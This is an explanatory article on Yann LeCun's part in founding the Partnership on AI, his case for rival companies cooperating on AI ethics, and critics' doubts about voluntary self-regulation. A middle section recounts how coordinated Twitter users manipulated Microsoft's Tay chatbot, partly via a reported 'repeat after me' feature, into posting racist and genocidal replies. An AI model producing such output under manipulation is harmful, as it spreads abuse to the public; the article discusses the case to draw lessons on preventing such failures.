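# Yann LeCun's role in founding the Partnership on AI

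## How the Partnership on AI was founded and what LeCun did in it

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organization that studies artificial intelligence and recommends voluntary best practices for building and using it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016. Google took part with DeepMind, the London AI company it had bought in 2014. Yann LeCun represented Facebook.

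LeCun is a computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the branch of AI in which neural networks learn to recognize complex patterns. He has been a professor at New York University (NYU) since 2003, according to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. In December 2013 Facebook chose him to head its new AI centre, as Lever (2013) reported for the news agency AFP, and he directed the resulting laboratory, Facebook AI Research, until 2017. He kept his university post throughout, and first brought several of the future partners together at the university.

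### The New York symposium of January 2016

On 11 and 12 January 2016, NYU hosted a symposium called "The Future of Artificial Intelligence". LeCun organized it with a team of NYU colleagues, according to *The Future of AI* (Tegmark, 2016), a note for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. The Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, paid part of the cost. Its grant record, *New York University*, names LeCun and gives the subject as AI research "and its impact on society", so the plan for the symposium included AI's social effects.

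The guests came from universities and companies that competed with LeCun's employer. Eric Horvitz represented Microsoft's research division, Demis Hassabis DeepMind, and John Kelly IBM. They were optimistic about what AI could do for the world but disagreed about when it might match human abilities. Hassabis hoped for major progress within decades, while Horvitz thought the goal might be quite far off.

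Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave the opening talk. By Tegmark's account, he asked the AI community to rally around three goals, which Hassabis repeated: AI should benefit the many and not the few; research should be open, responsible and socially engaged; and developers should establish best practices to minimize risks and maximize benefits. In the editorial *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar, an NYU professor of information systems, recalled the same talk as a case for open research, in contrast to military-funded work that is often classified, and for collaboration between industry and universities.

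The five companies adopted similar language in September, promising to spread AI's benefits widely, keep research open and formulate best practices. But neither Tegmark nor Dhar mentioned a plan for a joint organization, and the founders did not trace the Partnership to the symposium in their launch statements. The symposium was therefore an antecedent, but the evidence does not show that it was the origin. LeCun was nonetheless gathering rival companies to discuss AI's effects on society more than eight months before his own company committed to the Partnership.

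### From informal talks to the announcement

Research staff held the talks that led directly to the Partnership. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) dated the conversations among scientists at the five companies to "the past year or so", and the first informal discussion of a non-profit to earlier in 2016. Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM, said in an NPR report carried by WGBH that the companies had been talking about it informally "for many years". Both accounts could be right if the companies had long talked in general terms and only recently discussed founding an organization. Neither account identifies who first proposed it. A conversation at LeCun's symposium in January 2016 may have helped, but that is a guess.

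Horvitz told reporters that exaggerated talk of AI's dangers had become an "echo chamber of anxiety", and that this had helped push him and his colleagues into forming the group. Statt, in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, a report for The Verge, cited the prospect of government regulation as another pressure. Horvitz also described practical worries in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). He said that systems trained on data with hidden biases can produce biased decisions, often without their designers noticing. He also mentioned doctors who want to know why a program has marked one patient as high-risk and not another, which the software of the time could seldom explain. Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific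 society, told NPR that companies had sometimes had to make up their own best practices.

The companies announced the partnership at the New York headquarters of Watson, IBM's AI business. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists LeCun among the partnership's six leaders. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, were co-chairs. The other three were Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics researcher at IBM; Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning; and Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google. DeepMind's own notice, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016), includes a photograph from the day of LeCun standing with Horvitz, Rossi and Suleyman. The caption describes all four as founding members.

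LeCun said little publicly about the launch. The joint press release, reprinted in icrunchdata's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, ends with a statement from each company. LeCun's is four sentences about public trust and open collaboration among researchers. Parloff's (2016) Fortune article, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, quotes him from that statement. The co-chairs, Horvitz and Suleyman, gave the press most of its explanations of the project, so most of what the public learned about the founders' thinking came from them.

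### What the companies set up

The founding companies funded the Partnership. In the press release, they promised money and research resources. Xconomy reported that the pledge covered several years and that the companies did not disclose the amount. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* later described this first money as multi-year grants. The organization now classes its main corporate funding as charitable contributions for general operations, which donors cannot earmark for a particular program. This rule is meant to keep a company from buying influence over a piece of research, but the organization as a whole still depends on its corporate members, although foundations contribute too.

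The founders divided control of the board to balance the companies' funding. The press release promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors, and Parloff reported a planned board of ten with one seat for each of the five companies. Horvitz called the design "fiercely independent". The bylaws still require the even split. Under the Partnership's present rules, the directors approve its overall research strategy and new members but do not decide the content or outcome of individual projects. A company's director therefore cannot rewrite a recommendation that would cost the company money.

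The members were to do research and publish it under an open license, which lets anyone read and reuse it. The press release listed the subjects: ethics, fairness and inclusivity; transparency, privacy and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together); collaboration between people and AI systems; and the trustworthiness and reliability of the technology. According to eWeek, the group also meant to publish the details of its discussions and meetings.

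On its new website the group posted eight principles, the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. In the first five, members undertake to:

- seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible;
- educate the public and listen to it;
- support open research and dialogue on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI;
- treat AI research as accountable to a broad range of stakeholders;
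- include representatives of the business community.

The sixth tenet, the longest, covers privacy and security, the interests of everyone AI may affect, the social responsibility of researchers and the reliability of the technology. It also commits members to opposing uses of AI that would violate "international conventions or human rights". The seventh is that people should be able to understand how AI systems work. In the eighth, members say they will strive for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists and engineers. The eighth is closest to what LeCun said in his press statement, but the other founders used similar language, so the resemblance isn't evidence that he wrote it.

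Horvitz is the only source for how the founders agreed on the tenets' wording. He told Xconomy that he had felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, but that drafts came back from some of the other companies with signs of "legal review" of what the words might mean for business. He did not think that anyone had compromised in the end. He did not name those companies, so it is unclear whether LeCun had the same freedom at Facebook. The finished text would have posed little legal risk, since members "endeavor to uphold" the tenets, and the list contains no penalty, no complaints procedure and no test for outsiders to judge whether a member had kept to them.

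The companies also declared that the Partnership did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", though Horvitz expected its research to help regulators find the specific contexts in which rules for AI might be appropriate. The organization kept to this position while LeCun was on the board. Its first executive director, Terah Lyons, told a US House committee that the Partnership was not a lobbying organization but intended to be a resource to policymakers (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*).

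Reporters at the launch asked whether the companies meant to govern the field themselves. Statt reported that Horvitz, Suleyman and other representatives replied that the group was in no way a regulatory body. Statt did not name the others, so it is uncertain whether LeCun was among them. "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions," Suleyman said. He said the companies had come to learn from one another what was working and to be open about where they were struggling. Horvitz added that the group had no objection to including government bodies. Statt noted that the sixth tenet appeared to cover automated weapons and surveillance, but that it was unclear how the Partnership could keep a member from taking a defence contract or helping to build AI for the police. The founders said they hoped to set an example for the rest of the industry. This fits the Partnership's design, since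 it could not compel anyone and could work only through what it published and its members' willingness to follow it.

### LeCun on the board, January 2017 to November 2018

The Partnership named its first full board on 27 January 2017, the day it announced that Apple was joining. Apple's arrival brought the company seats to six, so the board had twelve members instead of the planned ten. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reproduced the statement. LeCun sat for Facebook, Herbrich for Amazon, Horvitz for Microsoft, Rossi for IBM, Tom Gruber for Apple, and Corrado for Google and DeepMind together. Suleyman was not on the list because, as the Partnership later explained, Google and DeepMind share one seat and take turns in it. He evidently had a turn later, since the Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members*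 (2020) reports that Thore Graepel replaced him.

Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the six independent directors who joined that day. AFP's report, *Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice* (2017), also named him. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, which is why Amodei was an independent director and LeCun a corporate one. The other five independent directors were Kambhampati of the AAAI, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and the economist Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute. OpenAI still had a representative on the board in April 2018, according to Lyons, who did not name the person. LeCun and Amodei therefore served together from the start of 2017, probably for more than a year.

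The organization grew quickly in that time. In 2017, 22 more organizations joined in a single round, according to a Partnership update that eBay, a member, also published as *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*. The members held their first general meeting in Berlin the same year. By April 2018 the Partnership had more than 50 member organizations, and over 120 of their people were taking part in its first working groups. These groups covered AI and labor, AI in safety-critical uses such as medicine and transport, and fairness, transparency and accountability. Each had two chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit member.

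Little is known about what LeCun himself did in these months. Lyons did not mention him in her testimony. The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, which looks back over the organization's first decade, quotes two founders, Suleyman and Corrado, and does not mention LeCun. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* credits "a group of AI researchers" from the companies with setting it up, without specifying what each of them did. None of these accounts connects LeCun with a particular tenet, working group or board decision. If the present limits on directors already applied in 2017, he would have voted on strategy and membership and left the projects to others, which may partly explain why there is so little public record of his work. He was a founder in the sense that he represented one of the founding companies from the first day, but nobody has documented whether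 he also helped shape the organization.

LeCun's time on the board ended in 2018. The Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018), dated 7 November, announced that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had replaced him as Facebook's representative. Quiñonero Candela was a director of engineering who had built Facebook's Applied Machine Learning team, which applied AI research to the company's products, and he had recently turned to new questions that included the ethics of AI. LeCun had by then been on the full board for a little over 21 months. He had also stopped directing the laboratory to become Facebook's chief AI scientist, but the Partnership did not link the two events. It gave no reason for the change except that company directors serve limited terms, and Apple replaced Gruber at the same time. The staff thanked both men for "their dedication, their vision, and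 their service" in the founding period but did not mention anything specific that either had done.

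## Why LeCun said rival companies should work together on AI ethics

LeCun appears rarely in the Partnership's own documents, but he explained his reasons for it in several interviews. He never gave the whole argument in one place. The fullest version is in a 2017 interview with a French journal, and his shorter remarks from 2014 onwards add some of what it leaves out.

### What he said up to the launch

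In May 2014, five months after Facebook hired him, LeCun answered questions from the public on Reddit. FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* dates the session to the 15th. When a user asked about his hopes and fears for AI, he said societies would need "guidelines and safety measures to prevent misuses of AI", as they had with nuclear technology and biotechnology. They would also need rules, for instance to protect privacy. He thought there was time for this because AI would arrive gradually. He did not suggest that companies should write the guidelines together.

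In his September 2016 press statement, which icrunchdata reprinted in full, LeCun said that "researchers in industry" took seriously "the trust people have in us" to keep human values in mind as they advanced AI. He said Facebook wanted to move the whole research community forward by "openly collaborating with our peers" and sharing its results. He therefore gave public trust as a motive for collaboration, but the benefit he described was mostly progress in research, and he named no harm that cooperation would prevent. Horvitz's statement in the same release was more specific, listing topics that included privacy, bias and safety.

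Horvitz also told Xconomy that rivalry makes the whole industry work faster, because a company with slightly better algorithms gets much more attention. Research on the social effects had not kept pace. LeCun did not make this argument in his press statement or in his 2017 interviews.

According to a WIRED reporter's paraphrase, LeCun said at the launch briefing that it would be crucial to create a dialogue beyond the rather small world of AI researchers. The reporter then gave three examples of failures that a more diverse group of people might catch before release: a chatbot that repeated racist phrases from Twitter, an AI beauty contest that rated black people as less attractive than white people, and a crime-risk score that appeared to be biased against black people. LeCun used the chatbot as an example himself the following year. A Future Worth Thinking About, the blog of a philosopher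 WIRED interviewed, reproduces part of the magazine's report.

LeCun came closest to explaining why companies had to work together in *Q&A*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine. He said there were questions about how companies deploy AI, how the public and governments perceive it, and "the ethics of testing, reliability, and many other things". He and his colleagues thought these questions "went beyond a single company". He also argued that machines could make less biased decisions than people, who have little time for each decision and rely on their biases to save effort. He said this would only work if developers applied AI in unbiased ways, and that researchers were working on techniques to check for that.

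### The interview in Défis

In 2017, Défis, a journal of the French security and justice studies institute INHESJ, published an interview with LeCun titled *Apprendre aux machines à penser* ("Teaching machines to think"). The interviewer asked whether AI might become a Trojan horse for industrial or government interests. LeCun called public concern legitimate given "the growing monopoly of the giants of the Internet industry" (translated from the French, like the other quotations from this interview).

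LeCun then described two risks. The first was that someone could deliberately train bias into a system. He imagined a foreign company building a system to detect criminals from images, and businesses exploiting systematic biases to raise sales and deceive consumers. The second was that companies cannot foresee or control every misuse of their inventions. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. "We must anticipate this kind of abuse," he said, adding that this was also the point of the Partnership.

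The interviewer then asked whether a non-binding form of control was possible and whether the values that people build into these systems were really legitimate. He or she also asked whether the state or the internet giants should decide, and whether this was what the Partnership was for.

LeCun said Europeans were more afraid of companies intruding on their personal data than of governments doing so, while Americans feared government intrusion more. He added that companies remained subject to each country's rules and laws. He then said it was imperative to anticipate AI's abuses, and that the companies had founded the Partnership with this in mind.

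Much of the rest of his answer is the 2016 press release in French. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) carries the English text, and the matching passages include the group's aims, its funding and its promise not to lobby. Whether LeCun repeated the release or an editor added it, these passages are better evidence of the companies' agreed position than of his own thinking.

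LeCun gave a few details that are not in the release. He singled out Jason Furman, the economist on the board, because Furman had studied AI's economic consequences and social risks for the Obama administration. He named newer members, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Unicef, Sony, and research organizations in Hong Kong and India. He said the partnership's purpose was to prevent systematic bias in deployed systems and keep the industry "from going astray".

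LeCun explained what the Partnership was for and partly answered who should decide, saying that national laws bind the companies and that independent outsiders share in the Partnership's decisions. He never said whether non-binding control can work. He described what members would discuss and publish, without explaining why a company would follow advice that cost it money. Earlier in the interview, he had said that humanoid assistants would need to behave properly in society, which required a base of values common to different civilizations, but he did not suggest who could settle on those values.

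### The reasoning step by step

LeCun told INHESJ that machine learning accounted for more than 95% of AI's successes, and that Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and many start-ups all used it. New methods also reached the market very quickly. He said most speech recognition systems had switched to deep learning within about two years. A weakness in a common method could therefore turn up in many companies' products before anyone had studied it properly. LeCun did not draw that conclusion himself, but it would explain why he thought testing and reliability were too big for one company to handle.

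If no company can foresee every misuse, each will run into different failures, so they can all learn more by pooling what they know. Their reputations are also connected. LeCun wrote of the trust people have in "us", meaning researchers in industry generally. A scandal at one company could easily reduce trust in the others, which would give each company a selfish reason to warn its rivals.

Pooling has a limit, though, because engineers at five large technology companies are likely to miss some of the same things. A civil liberties group will probably look at a crime-detection system differently from the people who sell it, and members in other countries might notice problems that an American team would not. This fits LeCun's remark that cultural differences make a worldwide launch harder to predict. Publishing the results under an open license lets a start-up that never joined use them,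 and lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with the advice it helped to write.

The last step in the argument is for each company to behave better, which depends on the companies' willingness because the Partnership could not compel them. The argument works best for harms that also hurt the company responsible, as when Tay embarrassed Microsoft. Pooled knowledge would do little to stop a business that deceives consumers to raise its sales, LeCun's other example, because the business profits from the harm and already knows what it is doing.

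### What a shared body could have changed about Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and a group of users coordinated to abuse this. According to Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, it took less than 24 hours and 90,000 tweets for Tay to start producing racist and genocidal replies. Microsoft took it offline. LeCun said the company had not planned for this and could hardly have predicted it. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence, since its XiaoIce chatbot had about 40 million users in China, according to the company's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

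IBM, one of the future partners, had relevant experience. The Washington Post's *Not just Microsoft's Tay* (2016) recounts that an IBM researcher once fed the company's Watson system all of Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and the researcher's team had to remove the dictionary. But the press had already covered this, so Microsoft did not need a partnership to learn about it. Watson's case also differed from Tay's, because Watson picked up bad language from a source its own developers chose, while strangers deliberately attacked Tay.

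Someone outside the big laboratories might have given Microsoft a more useful warning. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a painting bot on Twitter, told Popular Science that Microsoft had been naive and had not considered what people might submit. He believed that most bots that reply to users were vulnerable to this kind of attack. If Microsoft had consulted someone like him before the launch, it would at least have expected organized abuse. This supports LeCun's view that the conversation had to include more people. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studied automated news bots at the University of Maryland, thought that Microsoft could have reduced the backlash by being more open about its training data and methods. A shared body could have recommended such disclosure to all its members.

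Even if Microsoft had known about the attack, it would not have known how to stop it. Champandard said that no finite list of banned words would solve the problem, and that a list of approved replies would defeat the purpose of a bot. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech hoped to teach machines social behavior through stories, but had tried his method only in simulations. A joint body in early 2016 would therefore have had no technical fix to offer. It could have suggested simple precautions, such as a smaller launch, human review of what Tay learned, or removing the "repeat after me" function that Tay reportedly had. But to get that advice, Microsoft would have had to show its competitors an unreleased product, and it could have ignored what they said.

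Cooperation between rival companies seems easier after an AI failure than before one. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies repeat the same mistakes because AI has no "collective memory" of its failures, whereas aviation records its failures in databases. McGregor started the AI Incident Database to provide that memory, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names the Partnership as the database's sponsor. The database held more than 1,000 reports by 2020 and now includes Tay, with the text of Microsoft's apology. It is intended for product managers, risk officers and engineers, who can stop a similar product before its launch. LeCun had left the board by the time McGregor described the database, but it is close to the pooled knowledge LeCun had argued for.

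### Whether he meant it to replace regulation

A 2017 Axios interview, *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, provides the best evidence of whether LeCun saw the Partnership as a substitute for public rules. The reporter described a hedge fund's program that maximizes returns by buying up food and destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society has many checks and balances. He said most companies work for neither good nor evil and are "just maximizing profits", but "all sorts of rules and laws" keep the economy from going haywire. He added, "It will be the same thing for AI."

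LeCun brought up the Partnership only after this, describing it as a forum where companies and groups like the ACLU could discuss how to deploy AI safely and without bias. He said the issues were so important that "they must be discussed in public".

LeCun seems to have seen cooperation between companies as a complement to regulation. If companies simply maximize profits, their goodwill cannot be the main safeguard, and he relied on law for that. His 2014 call for rules and his remark to INHESJ about national laws are consistent with this reading. Axios went further in its introduction, paraphrasing him as saying that society "must regulate the technology". In the answers it printed, he did not specify whether he meant new laws for AI or existing laws that applied to everyone. He addressed that question more directly in his US Senate testimony in 2023. He did complain to INHESJ that "excess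 of control" was holding back innovation, but he was talking about how France manages and funds its researchers.

### The harms he had in mind

LeCun was mainly concerned about bias, misuse and, above all, inequality. He told INHESJ that inequality was probably the main harmful consequence of progress in AI, that societies would have to rethink how they distribute wealth, and that a universal minimum income deserved consideration. He made a similar point to Axios and complained that many politicians refused to recognize the question. Redistributing a country's wealth is a matter for governments. Companies cannot do it by exchanging best practices, so the Partnership could at most study the problem.

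LeCun did not consider loss of human control a pressing danger. In 2014 he said that people should take existential risk very seriously but that machines were still very far from posing one. By early 2016 he was more dismissive. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* reports that he gave a similar answer in a Quora question session, saying that it was not impossible but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". When Facebook began a campaign to explain AI to the public, he told reporters that the technology was neither magic nor Terminator (Fortune, 2016). In Défis, however, he called AI an opportunity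 and not a threat provided that "it remains under our control".

Others involved in the Partnership also focused on the near term. In WGBH's *Tech giants team up to tackle the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2016), Banavar of IBM described the group's goals as near-term, and Kambhampati hoped it would deal with practical concerns instead of distant doomsday scenarios. LeCun's case for cooperation suits near-term problems well. He told Axios that learning to build safe AI would take time, as it had with airplanes that don't crash. Engineers can learn this way when they survive their mistakes and can study them. Microsoft could switch Tay off within a day and tell others what had gone wrong, but learning from mistakes would be far less reassuring with a system that nobody could switch off.

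## The case against company-led ethics bodies, and the Partnership's record

LeCun's argument depends on companies following advice that nobody can force them to follow. Critics doubted they would, and some suspected the companies' real aim was to keep lawmakers away. The main critics did not accuse LeCun personally, and most of the events they described happened after he left the board in November 2018.

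### Whether the companies wanted to avoid regulation

This charge is older than the Partnership. On 1 September 2016, four weeks before the launch, Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times article *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that people in the industry worried that regulators would make rules for their AI work. The companies were therefore "trying to create a framework for a self-policing organization".

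The full article, which a Stanford website reposted, is less clear about where this claim came from. Markoff cited four people involved in creating the group, who had no permission to discuss it publicly, for its basic aim of making sure that AI research benefits people. He gave no source for the worry about regulators, though it may have come from the same four people. The article does not mention LeCun.

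Two people Markoff quoted by name accepted some regulation. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, said government had a role but that policies often lag behind technology. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said there was "a right way and a wrong way" to regulate. He had just co-written a Stanford report that called attempts to regulate AI in general misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from field to field. Horvitz funded the Stanford group, so its report wasn't entirely independent of the companies' plans.

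At the launch, Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" body willing to work with public agencies. This does not refute Markoff's report, since a company can welcome narrow rules for medicine or driving and still hope to avoid a general AI law. But the founders also said the Partnership would not police anyone, which makes it harder to argue that they were offering it as a replacement for regulation. Without a policing role, the Partnership had less power than the organization Markoff had described.

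Rodrigo Ochigame made the charge in more detail in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), after 14 months as a graduate researcher under Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership. Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that require technical adjustments, and that they promote "ethical AI" to prevent laws that would restrict or ban their products. The article used facial recognition as its example. Four American cities had banned it in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require measures such as tests for bias. If Ochigame is right, the founders were sincerely open to some regulation, but only to rules that would do little harm to their business.

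### The dispute over a California bail bill

Ochigame's main evidence about the Partnership itself concerns S.B. 10, a California bill that abolished cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms to score defendants before trial. The bill required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in these tools. In November 2018, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council. They wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Seven months earlier, Lyons had told Congress that the Partnership was not a lobbying organization. Ochigame accepted that the statement might not legally count as lobbying but saw it as a clear attempt to influence legislation.

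Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the scoring tools altogether, because records of arrests and convictions are a poor guide to how a person will behave. The Partnership's draft instead set out minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. One colleague complained in an internal email that the draft would "validate" the tools by treating bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that no non-profit "has any power in PAI". The staff responded by adding that many experts believe courts can never justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought this was an easy concession, because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such tools.

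Ito privately shared some of these complaints. He told David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that don't seem to work well. Ochigame also described a conversation in January 2019 in which Ito and Suleyman talked about ethical AI campaigns having turned into "whitewashing", though both men said they had started out with better motives. Neither answered The Intercept's requests for comment. Ochigame urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the Media Lab stayed, and the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* still lists it as a partner.

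The emails are good evidence that some outside members felt powerless, and the staff's message shows that the Partnership wanted to affect public policy, but they are weaker evidence of a corporate plan. Ochigame did not show that any company had asked for the milder wording, and by Ochigame's account the companies had no product to protect. The Partnership also took a firmer position later. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* reported that it had publicly opposed algorithms in pretrial risk assessment. In 2020, according to its anniversary page, the Partnership published a paper arguing that the authorities should not use PATTERN, a racially biased risk assessment tool. The US Bureau of Prisons had used such scores to decide whom to release early during the pandemic.

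### Principles without sanctions

A Future Worth Thinking About reproduces another objection, which a WIRED reporter raised at the launch: even if the members agreed on ethical principles, they would have no way to ensure that anyone followed them. Suleyman replied that enforcement was not the objective. Banavar of IBM acknowledged in an NPR report that the group would not stop rogue uses of AI, but he hoped its work would enter university courses and inspire new researchers. That could happen, but it would take years, and the researchers would still work for employers with products to sell.

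Luke Munn, a media scholar, objected that AI principles across the field mostly use vague terms and often lack any mechanism to make them work. His paper, the subject of an interview in Hendrix's *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (2022), points to more than 80 lists of such principles from governments, companies and other groups. The Partnership's tenets have the same weakness.

More recent evidence supports the critics. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared developers' reports on their models with evaluations by outsiders. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Interviews showed that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help with product adoption or regulatory compliance. Voluntary advice therefore seems to work best when a company already has a commercial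 or legal reason to follow it.

Some of the companies are now considering a stronger kind of self-regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Hassabis. FINRA can fine and expel its members, while the Partnership can only advise. Siegel had suggested the same model to Ito for search and social media companies, and Ito replied that he had concerns about self-regulation. If the new body gets powers like FINRA's, it would meet the objection about sanctions, but the companies would still fund the body that supervises them.

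### Company money and the role of outside members

The founders responded to worries about company influence by splitting the board evenly between the companies and everyone else, so that neither side can outvote the other. The even split therefore offers little help to a member that wants to ban something the companies sell.

Access Now, an international digital rights organization, left over a disagreement of this kind in October 2020. When it joined about a year earlier, it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards. Its resignation letter alleged that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. Access Now also said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It wanted a ban on facial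 recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match that position.

Access Now based these claims on its own year as a member. It named no company, meeting or rejected proposal in its letter, so outsiders can't check most of them. But members did disagree about facial recognition. VentureBeat noted that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans. The Partnership published an educational resource about facial recognition and took no position on whether anyone should use it.

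Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most impact. She said that changing industry practice takes time and that the organization had been running programs for only two years. As evidence of progress, she cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos and images). Joining a contest is a modest change for companies of that size. She also said that work on fairness had influenced some members but declined to name them. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, which made its influence hard for outsiders to judge.

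Civil society groups still belong to the Partnership. In 2020, more than half of its 100-plus members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups. It had 128 partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024*, and more than 150 by July 2026, according to a Partnership on AI (2026) announcement. The 2025 list includes the ACLU, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, as well as all the founding companies. Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, which were members in 2020, are no longer on the list, which does not include reasons for their absence.

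The Partnership also receives money from foundations. In May 2026, it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a philanthropic fund, according to another Partnership on AI (2026) announcement. That equals about 8% of the $6.4 million it spent on its programs in 2024, according to its tax filing, *Form 990 (2024)* (Partnership on AI, 2026).

### What the Partnership produced and what companies did with it

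Three of the Partnership's projects show how much its influence has varied. All three appeared after LeCun had left the board, so crediting or blaming him for them would require further evidence.

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, places the fewest demands on companies, which do not have to report their failures to it or consult it before a launch. The Partnership on AI calls it an essential tool for researchers and developers but does not name a company that changed a product because of it. Reported AI incidents have continued to increase, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but this is weak evidence about the database's value, since people now use far more AI and may also be better at reporting its failures.

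The clearest change in a company's conduct came from the Partnership's guidance on data enrichment, the work of labeling and preparing data for AI systems. The guidance asks companies to set fair conditions for these workers, who are often employed by outside vendors. *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022) describes how DeepMind spent about a year developing its practices with the Partnership. DeepMind then adopted the recommendations across the organization, according to the Partnership on AI's *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*.

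The Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* reports that DeepMind decided to use vendors only in regions where the vendors would pay workers in cash instead of gift cards or vouchers. DeepMind also added a step to its review process to identify projects that involve data workers, so that reviewers could assess them against the guidelines. Both accounts come from the organizations involved, but the changes are concrete enough for an outsider to check. They do not seem to have led to wider openness. The Partnership's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that the 13 developers of large AI models it examined had not published research on risks related to worker abuse and labor sourcing.

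The Partnership's framework on synthetic media, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video, has had more support and less reliable results. It began in February 2023 with ten supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC. Microsoft and Meta, Facebook's parent company, joined that June, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023). The framework asks companies to tell audiences when AI has made or changed what they are seeing. Supporters publish case studies of how they apply it, and 16 organizations had done so by the end of 2024. The collection includes the Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* and a study from Meta. Meta's study describes how the company changed its labels in response to user feedback, so it is hard to know how much the framework itself contributed.

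In 2025, reporters at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested platforms' labeling by publishing 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled only 169. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Claire Leibowicz, who leads the Partnership's work on AI and trust, said the results proved the need for "rigorous verification" and that companies should not use complexity "as a shield for inaction". The Partnership could evidently criticize its members in public, but it had not got them to label AI content reliably.

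Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second, smaller test, in which four of the five platforms, all but Instagram, had improved within months. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labeling 67% of the AI content, while Meta's Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which supports the framework, but Pinterest is not on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners, so support for the framework did not predict how well a platform would do. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, concluded that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a little too harsh given the improvement, though press attention and approaching laws may have been the reason for it.

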